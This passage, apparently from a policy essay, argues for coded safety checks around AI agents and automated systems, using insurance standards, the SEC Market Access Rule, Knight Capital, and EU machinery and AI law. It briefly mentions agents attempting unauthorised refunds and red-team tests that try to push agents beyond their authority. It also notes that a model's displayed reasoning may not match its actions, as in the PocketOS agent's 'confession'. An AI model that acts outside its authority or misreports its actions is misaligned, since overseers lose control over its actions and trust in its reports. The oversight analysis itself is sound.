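Some insurers cover AI agents. Armilla AI (2026) announced limits of up to $25 million per organisation, including cover for autonomous agents. *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* (Araullo, 2026) describes a joint product that specifies in advance which policy pays when a loss involves both a cyberattack and AI. Testudo covers businesses that use other companies' generative AI, but not the developers, and promises no "invasive, time-consuming audits". Without such audits, its policy is easier to buy, but Testudo has little chance of finding out whether a customer's refund limit is enforced in code or only stated in a prompt.

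The clearest link between insurance and non-learned controls comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures agents and certifies them against its own standard, AIUC-1. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make firms take certain steps to get certified. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, uses an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund as an example. It lists the evidence that a firm could show:

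- the configuration that authorises and validates tool calls
- limits on the rate or value of transactions
- records of tool calls
- human approval for sensitive actions, as a supplement
- a test in which an independent assessor tries to make the agent act outside its authority

A transaction limit or a list of permitted tools is nearly always a few lines of code, so the controls AIUC-1 refers to are non-learned in practice. But it doesn't seem to require code, and a firm might use a model for some of the validation. The testing rules are stricter, and myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* reproduces a mandatory requirement that outside experts test an agent's tool calls at least every three months. Repeated tests could reveal that an update had disabled a check, which a one-off certification would miss.

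AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It has an interest in certifying paying customers, much as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike those agencies, AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes an insured loss, which gives it a reason to be strict.

### What business buyers can demand

Customers who bear the damage have their own reason to want a guard. In the example, dropping the guard saves the firm $330,000 and costs other people $1.12 million. If those people are all customers, they could pay the firm an extra $500,000 a year to keep it, or five cents for each of ten million actions, and both sides would be better off.

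A large business can make this kind of bargain. It can refuse to sign until its security team has seen the controls, and it can write a limit into the contract. Published checklists make this easier. The Secure Controls Framework's *Tool & API Invocation Controls* lists four mechanisms for agents' tool calls: format validation, rate limits, access controls and output validation. The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for AI customers include checking whether vendors must prove that they have fixed problems.

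AIUC's response to the consultation also mentions audit rights and a duty on vendors to notify customers of changes. Such a duty could have kept NEDA from promoting Tessa after Cass added generative replies. AIUC advises banks to keep records of an agent's tool calls, permissions and blocked actions rather than rely on the reasoning the model displays, which may not match what it did. The PocketOS agent's "confession" is an example of this problem. A coded check produces the record an auditor wants, because each decision follows from a stated rule and a recorded value.

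Most public evidence about buyers' demands comes from companies that sell to them. Insurance Journal (2025) relays AIUC's claim that its standard covers the safeguards that "matter most to enterprise buyers". AI News reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, presents its certification as a way to help companies deploy agents at scale, and that agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75% of the requirements. These statements show that vendors expect safeguards to help sales. Salesforce's return to scripted steps is better evidence of buyers' demands, because the company redesigned a product instead of just advertising a certificate.

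Consumers have much less power, because they accept standard terms when they buy a car or subscribe to a chatbot, and they can't inspect the code. Bystanders have no contract to negotiate. Elaine Herzberg wasn't Uber's customer, and passengers who wanted a smooth ride had no reason to bargain for her safety. Pressure from buyers mainly protects buyers, so bystanders depend on liability and regulation.

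### Liability doesn't favour code

Someone who wants to preserve non-learned components might object that liability rewards anything that prevents harm, including a learned guard. Suppose a learned guard prevents 90% of incidents and costs $700,000 a year in total, while a coded one prevents 80% and costs $810,000. If the firm bears 60% of the harm, it picks the learned guard, because it gains $380,000 a year from that guard and only $150,000 from the coded one. Society also gains more from the learned guard, $1.1 million a year compared with $790,000.

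That is usually a strength of liability. Its aim is to prevent injuries and losses, and a law that favoured code for its own sake would protect even the airline baggage check that was nearly always wrong. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that a company may be "managing appearances" if its safety strategy consists only of guardrails. Their firm sells AI governance software, and by guardrails they mostly mean simple output filters. But they are right that misleading financial advice can create liability without containing a banned word.

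Liability may still slightly favour simple coded checks, because it is easier to prove that a $100 limit was missing than that a classifier was poorly trained. Firms might then keep some checks mainly for their value in court. This could preserve useful limits, but also rules that block harmless work and protect nobody.

The objection is much stronger for catastrophes. In the earlier example of a $50 million firm that could cause $5 billion of damage, removing the risk would be worth $500,000 a year to society but at most $5,000 to the firm. The firm would therefore leave out a hard limit that cost $100,000 a year, even if it would eliminate the risk. Even with a $25 million insurance policy, the firm could cover only 1.5% of the loss. Stricter liability can't make the firm pay the rest because it doesn't have the money, so a government would have to require either far more insurance or the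 hard limit itself.

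## Regulation that requires or favours non-learned checks

If a government doubts that liability will make firms keep a safety check, it can require every firm to have that check. It can also make approval harder to get for learned safety components, which makes coded ones cheaper by comparison, or it can require a particular result and let firms choose how to achieve it.

| Type of rule | What the firm must do | Example | Effect on non-learned checks |
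|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Install a particular check | US Market Access Rule for stockbrokers | Every firm has one |
| Approval burden | Get an outside body to assess a learned safety part | EU Machinery Regulation | Code becomes relatively cheaper |
| Outcome standard | Achieve a result, such as avoiding a certain collision | UN rules for automated cars | The firm decides |

### "Naked" access to stock exchanges

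The clearest requirement for non-learned checks is in share trading, where trading a few thousandths of a second faster can make money. US stock exchanges accept only registered brokers as members. By 2009 many brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds trade under the broker's identification code. Some of these customers' orders went straight to the exchange without any check by the broker. Traders called this "naked" access.

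The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended naked access in November 2010 by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that the practice made up 38% of daily US share trading. That figure may be too high, since a broker's letter to the agency put the share between 10% and 38%.

The SEC illustrated the danger with a hypothetical faulty trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second. If each order is for 300 shares at $20 and nobody notices for two minutes, the program places 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Smaller accidents had already happened. In September 2008, mistaken orders from a single firm drove Google's share price down by as much as 93%. A year later, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a broker that traded through it far exceeded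 its credit limits.

Brokers were already legally responsible for every trade under their code, but this liability alone hadn't kept the checks in place. Some relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. A large enough error could also harm other traders, or cost more than the broker could pay.

Competition made the problem worse. Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, and the SEC feared that rivals would eventually force them to. A simple game with invented yearly profits, in millions of dollars, shows how this could happen:

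| | Broker B keeps its checks | Broker B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **Broker A keeps its checks** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 13 |
| **Broker A drops them** | A earns 13, B earns 5 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Broker A earns more by dropping its checks, whatever broker B does, because it wins customers who want speed. The same is true of B. Both therefore drop their checks and earn 8 each after occasional losses, although each would earn 10 if both kept them. Neither can fix this alone, but a rule that requires both to keep their checks lets each earn 10 without losing customers to the other.

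### What the Market Access Rule requires

Under the rule, a broker's controls have to work before an order reaches the exchange:

1. They reject the order if it would take the customer past a pre-set credit limit, or the broker past a pre-set capital limit.
2. They reject it if its price or size is out of range, or if it looks like a duplicate.
3. They reject it if the law bars that customer from trading those shares, or if it breaks another rule that applies before trading.
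4. If the order passes and trades, the broker's surveillance staff get a report immediately.

The rule's text doesn't mention machine learning. It requires controls that are "reasonably designed", and a broker could presumably use a trained model to help spot mistaken orders. But a pre-set limit is a number somebody has chosen, so the natural way to enforce it is a comparison in code, as with the $100 refund limit. Unlike the refund limit, the rule covers each customer's total as well as single orders.

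The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. It may buy the software from another company, but not from the customer whose orders it will check, because the SEC didn't want customers to police themselves. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

### The cost in money and speed

The SEC estimated that complying with the rule would cost 1,375 brokers a total of about $114 million up front and $113 million a year, or roughly $82,000 a year each. Firms that commented on the proposal thought this was far too low. One put the cost of suitable technology at more than $2 million a year. If every broker had to pay that much, the yearly total would be more than $2.75 billion. The SEC replied that most brokers already had nearly everything the rule required.

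It also conceded that the checks would add delay, raise trading costs and perhaps reduce trading volume. The burden fell more heavily on some smaller firms, which had used naked access to keep up with large firms that had their own fast connections to the exchanges. These smaller firms fell behind once their orders had to pass through another broker's checks. One commenter warned that some trading firms would have to close because their strategies wouldn't work with the delay.

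A mandate can stop similar firms from competing by dropping their checks while still favouring large firms over small ones. The SEC accepted this disadvantage to small firms in order to remove a danger to the whole market. It estimated that only about 21 of the affected brokers met the legal definition of a small business, though that figure excludes trading firms that weren't brokers.

### Knight Capital

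Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had been subject to the rule for a year when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the failure:

1. Knight's order router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.
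2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest the function.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers.
4. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

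In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, roughly four times what the SEC expected the rule to cost the whole industry in a year.

Knight did have checks, but most of them examined orders before they entered the router, and none compared the orders leaving the router with those that had gone in. The monitor in the Simplex architecture, by contrast, tests what the complex component is about to do. Knight also had a price limit, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had.

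The most telling gap was that no code enforced the $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. The holdings grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic stop could have acted almost at once. Knight knew how to build one, since it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. For the firm as a whole, it relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them.

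This account involves no machine learning. As with the Therac-25, explicit code failed and no independent check stopped it. Knight also bore a very large share of the harm. The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) describes the company as at the edge of bankruptcy. Knight later merged with a rival, Getco. The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so a larger fine would probably not have given it much more reason to be careful.

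Knight's compliance work illustrates the objection that mandates encourage box-ticking. The SEC (2013) found that the firm's review mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and didn't focus on what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 was also defective, because it didn't state that the controls complied with the rule.

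A better review would have included a test in which engineers made a copy of the router send a stream of surplus orders to a simulated exchange and timed how long the system took to stop. Unlike an inventory, such a test can reveal a missing check. Regulators could include these tests in a mandate, much as the AIUC-1 insurance standard requires outside experts to test an agent's tool calls.

Knight's failure doesn't show that the Market Access Rule is useless. Knight broke the rule, and the SEC enforced it for the first time in that case. Nobody has counted the runaway programs that other brokers' checks stopped, because those orders never reached the market.

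### Third-party approval for learned safety parts

The EU's approach to machinery is less direct. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers machines from forklifts to industrial robots and replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Most manufacturers may assess their own machines and declare them safe, but an independent body must assess machines in a few categories.

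The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six of these categories. Several cover traditional hazards, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. Another covers safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and the last covers machines with such systems built in.

The European Commission can put a product on this list only if the product presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition. These conditions include a lack of agreed technical standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology, both of which describe machine learning fairly well. Learned parts get extra scrutiny because it is hard to know how they will behave, even without evidence that they have caused more accidents.

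Suppose a factory has a robot arm controlled by a neural network. If a hand-written interlock cuts the power whenever someone opens the gate, the interlock keeps people safe rather than the network, and the machine may avoid the special assessment. If the manufacturer removes the gate and relies on a trained camera system to spot people, that system needs outside approval. The regulation therefore favours the Simplex arrangement.

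The size of this advantage depends on how many machines the manufacturer sells. Suppose the assessment costs €50,000 and the camera system saves €200 per machine compared with a gate and interlock (both figures are invented). The camera is then cheaper for a manufacturer that sells more than 250 machines. A workshop that sells 100 will keep the interlock, while a large company that sells 10,000 will pay €5 per machine for the assessment and use the camera. An approval burden therefore favours large manufacturers, and it may do little to keep coded checks in the most widely sold machines.

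Such regulation can also discourage the use of a learned safety component that would make a machine safer. Nobody can write reliable rules for recognising a person in a camera image, so a forklift that brakes for pedestrians will probably use a trained detector. If getting the detector approved costs too much, the manufacturer may sell the forklift without automatic braking.

The phrase "self-evolving" could mean only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude most of today's products, since manufacturers usually freeze a model before they ship it. Intertek (2025) argues that it also covers frozen models, because they evolved during training and their behaviour is still hard to predict. On that reading, most safety parts based on machine learning face the stricter procedure. Intertek sells testing services and so benefits from a broad reading, but its argument is reasonable,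 because freezing a model doesn't make it predictable.

The regulation excludes cars and doesn't cover chatbots or software agents that control no machine. It lets a company show a non-compliant machine at a trade fair if the company takes adequate measures to protect people during the demonstration. A visible sign must also state that the machine doesn't comply and can't go on the market until it does. Uber's test rides on public roads had no such sign for other road users.

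### The EU's 2026 amendments

A machine with a learned safety part would also have come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems. After manufacturers complained of overlapping rules, the EU changed the law in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removes machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk regime and instructs the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from a German workplace-safety body, this change came at short notice and long remained contentious.

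These are the dates that now apply:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including third-party assessment |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply |

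The amendments don't change which machines need outside assessment, so that obligation still begins in January 2027. But the assessors will start work before the detailed AI requirements exist. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that the general safety requirements remain fully applicable in the meantime. Manufacturers can also rely on technical standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing from the trade-union side in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, counter that standards can't create protections that the law itself doesn't guarantee. They call the period until August 2028 a limbo.

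### How the AI Act treats hand-written rules

The AI Act also favours coded checks through its definition of AI. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. According to the preamble, the definition shouldn't cover systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". A refund limit or a door interlock on its own is therefore not an AI system, and the Act's duties don't apply to it.

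This exclusion gives firms only a limited reason to add coded checks. A bank that puts a coded limit around a high-risk lending model must still meet every duty that applied without the limit, because the model is still high-risk. The exclusion helps a firm only if the firm replaces the learned part entirely, or if a regulator assesses the safety part separately, as with machinery.

The Act's boundary also differs from the one between learned and non-learned components. A new annex gives assessors a code for AI systems based on expert systems, knowledge bases, search and optimisation, all of which people can build without training on data. The Act may cover a program that combines hundreds of hand-written medical rules to reach a diagnosis, though it clearly excludes one that compares 140 with 100.

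Rules drafted by a language model count as non-learned components, but it is debatable whether natural persons alone have defined them. A firm would have a stronger claim to the exclusion if an employee reviewed and adopted each rule.

### Relabelling

If the law treats learned safety parts more strictly than other learned parts, firms have an incentive to say that their parts aren't for safety. The 2026 amendments may make this easier. According to their preamble, an AI system has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience, automation or better performance don't have a safety function.

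Two forklift manufacturers could use the same trained camera system, with one selling it as emergency braking and the other as a feature that makes driving smoother. Drivers may come to rely on both equally, but the second manufacturer can argue that its system has no safety function.

Ståhl and Romani illustrate the consequences with a forklift whose system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The brake never engages, and no record shows why. They warn that any further narrowing of the term "safety component" could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. Under the present text, emergency braking still falls in that category if it is described honestly, because its purpose is to prevent collisions.

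The Machinery Regulation's definition makes this kind of relabelling harder. It depends on whether a function serves a protective measure and whether the risk could increase if the function fails. An assessor can determine both by studying the machine rather than its marketing. Because the amendments use the word "solely", a feature that improves both comfort and safety doesn't qualify for the exemption. A manufacturer that relabels its brake would still face product liability if someone got hurt, and a judge who saw how people used the machine might not accept the manufacturer's description.

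### Functional-safety standards

Technical standards often influence designs more than the laws that refer to them. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective functions that depend on a control system, such as stopping a press when a hand enters it. The main general standard, IEC 61508, grades these functions by how rarely they may fail. At the second of its four levels, a function in continuous use must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

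Testing alone makes it very hard to show that a neural network will fail dangerously less than once per million hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to be 95% confident, which is more than 340 years for one machine. For a short piece of code, they can inspect the logic and prove that it does what the specification requires. They still have to allow for hardware faults, but there are established methods for that. The standard advises against using AI to correct faults at every safety level except the lowest.

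ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, is more open to learned components. It classifies them by their role and by how well existing methods can verify them. Learned components that make safety decisions need the most scrutiny, and those fully isolated from the safety function need the least. The report also describes designs in which a supervising function keeps a learned component within safe limits. Its guidance is not binding.

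ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, takes a similar approach to road vehicles. A carmaker that uses AI in a safety-related function should argue, with evidence about the training data as well as the finished model, that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it can make this argument for a learned guard.

Under these documents, non-learned checks save firms money because a firm with a simple coded guard can retrain its main model without repeating the most demanding verification. Firms lose this saving when the harm is too complicated for a simple guard, as it often is in driving.

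### Outcome standards for automated cars

UN vehicle rules, which EU countries and Japan apply but the US doesn't, mostly specify how a car must perform. UN Regulation 157, on cars that keep their lane without supervision, contains a precise example. Suppose a slower vehicle cuts in ahead, and the automated car is closing on it at v metres per second. If the driver's side of the story is simple, with the cut-in visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the other vehicle holding its speed, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is more than

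v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s². At that rate, the car needs a distance of v² ÷ 12 to lose a speed difference of v, and it would cover that distance in v ÷ 12 seconds at its initial closing speed. The second term allows for delay. At a closing speed of 10 metres a second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of nearly 12 metres.

A carmaker can satisfy the rule with hand-written braking code, a neural network or both. The rule doesn't become outdated when the technology changes, and it gives no advantage to a coded check that performs badly. A firm could also use the formula in a validator that monitors a learned driving system, though the validator would depend on perception to measure the gap.

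Outcome standards are weak on rare harms because regulators can test only a sample of situations. Showing that a car causes less than one death per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a death, more than the 270 million in Waymo's analysis. A major software update could also make the earlier miles less relevant. A regulator that can't measure the outcome directly has to judge the design from documents.

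The NTSB (2019) recommended a version of this after the Tempe crash. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators before testing automated cars. Arizona would have experts evaluate the plan before granting a permit. The NTSB also asked the federal regulator, NHTSA, to require safety reports and judge whether the safeguards were appropriate. In these recommendations, it didn't ask either regulator to require emergency braking that stays on, although its investigators had evidence that such braking would probably have helped. A plan can cover dangers that no single check would catch, but its value depends on the people who evaluate it.

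### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake while a human driver stays responsible. It sets outcomes the driving software must achieve but lets the carmaker choose the design. The check it mandates is on the human driver rather than the learned software. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention and warn them if not.

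In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's supervised driving system under this regulation. Popa reported in September that the authority had kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, to protect commercial information. An EU-wide vote was due the following month.

The secrecy matters more under an outcome standard, which accepts any design that is safe enough, than it would under a mandate. If the law required a coded rule against entering a junction on red, anyone could ask whether Tesla had one, and Tesla could answer without revealing much. Under an outcome standard, the reasons for the approval are in the regulator's review. Outsiders who can't read that review can't tell whether the Dutch authority examined any independent check on Tesla's network, or how much the authority relied on the driver to catch mistakes.

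Tesla has a legitimate interest in hiding details that competitors could copy. A regulator could still publish a summary of the separate safeguards, the tests and the failures without describing how the network works. Other countries could then see what they were being asked to accept.

### Rules that outlast the technology

Critics worry that mandates freeze technology. If a government had ordered chatbot companies to use word lists in 2015, the companies might still be running them beside far better learned filters. Approval requirements can have the same effect, because a manufacturer that has paid to certify one version of a detector has a reason not to improve it.

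The Market Access Rule largely avoids this problem. It specifies what the checks must limit but leaves the amounts and the software to each broker. Like an agent's spending limit, a credit limit doesn't become obsolete when the algorithms improve. But because brokers choose the amounts, a broker could set the limit so high that it never blocks anything. The rule requires "appropriate" limits, so a regulator has to examine the numbers as well as the code.

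The Commission may remove a category from the Machinery Regulation's list as technology advances, but member states have to supply the accident data for such decisions only once every five years. Trained detectors could improve a lot in that time, and manufacturers would keep paying for a level of scrutiny that some of them no longer needed.

A mandate for AI agents could follow the approach used for brokers if it applied to the companies that carry out an agent's actions. It could require payment firms to enforce a total spending limit set by the account holder, and hosting companies to keep deleted databases recoverable for 48 hours, as Railway now does. No host would then lose customers to a rival that skipped the delay. Both checks cost little to run, neither requires a judgement about the agent's intentions, and both would still work if the agent's developer replaced the model.

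This approach doesn't extend to harmful advice, because no company stands between a chatbot and its user as a broker does between a trader and the exchange, and no pre-set number separates good advice from bad. To protect people like Tessa's users, a regulator would have to either set an outcome standard and find a way to test it, or require a human-written script and accept that the chatbot could answer far fewer questions.
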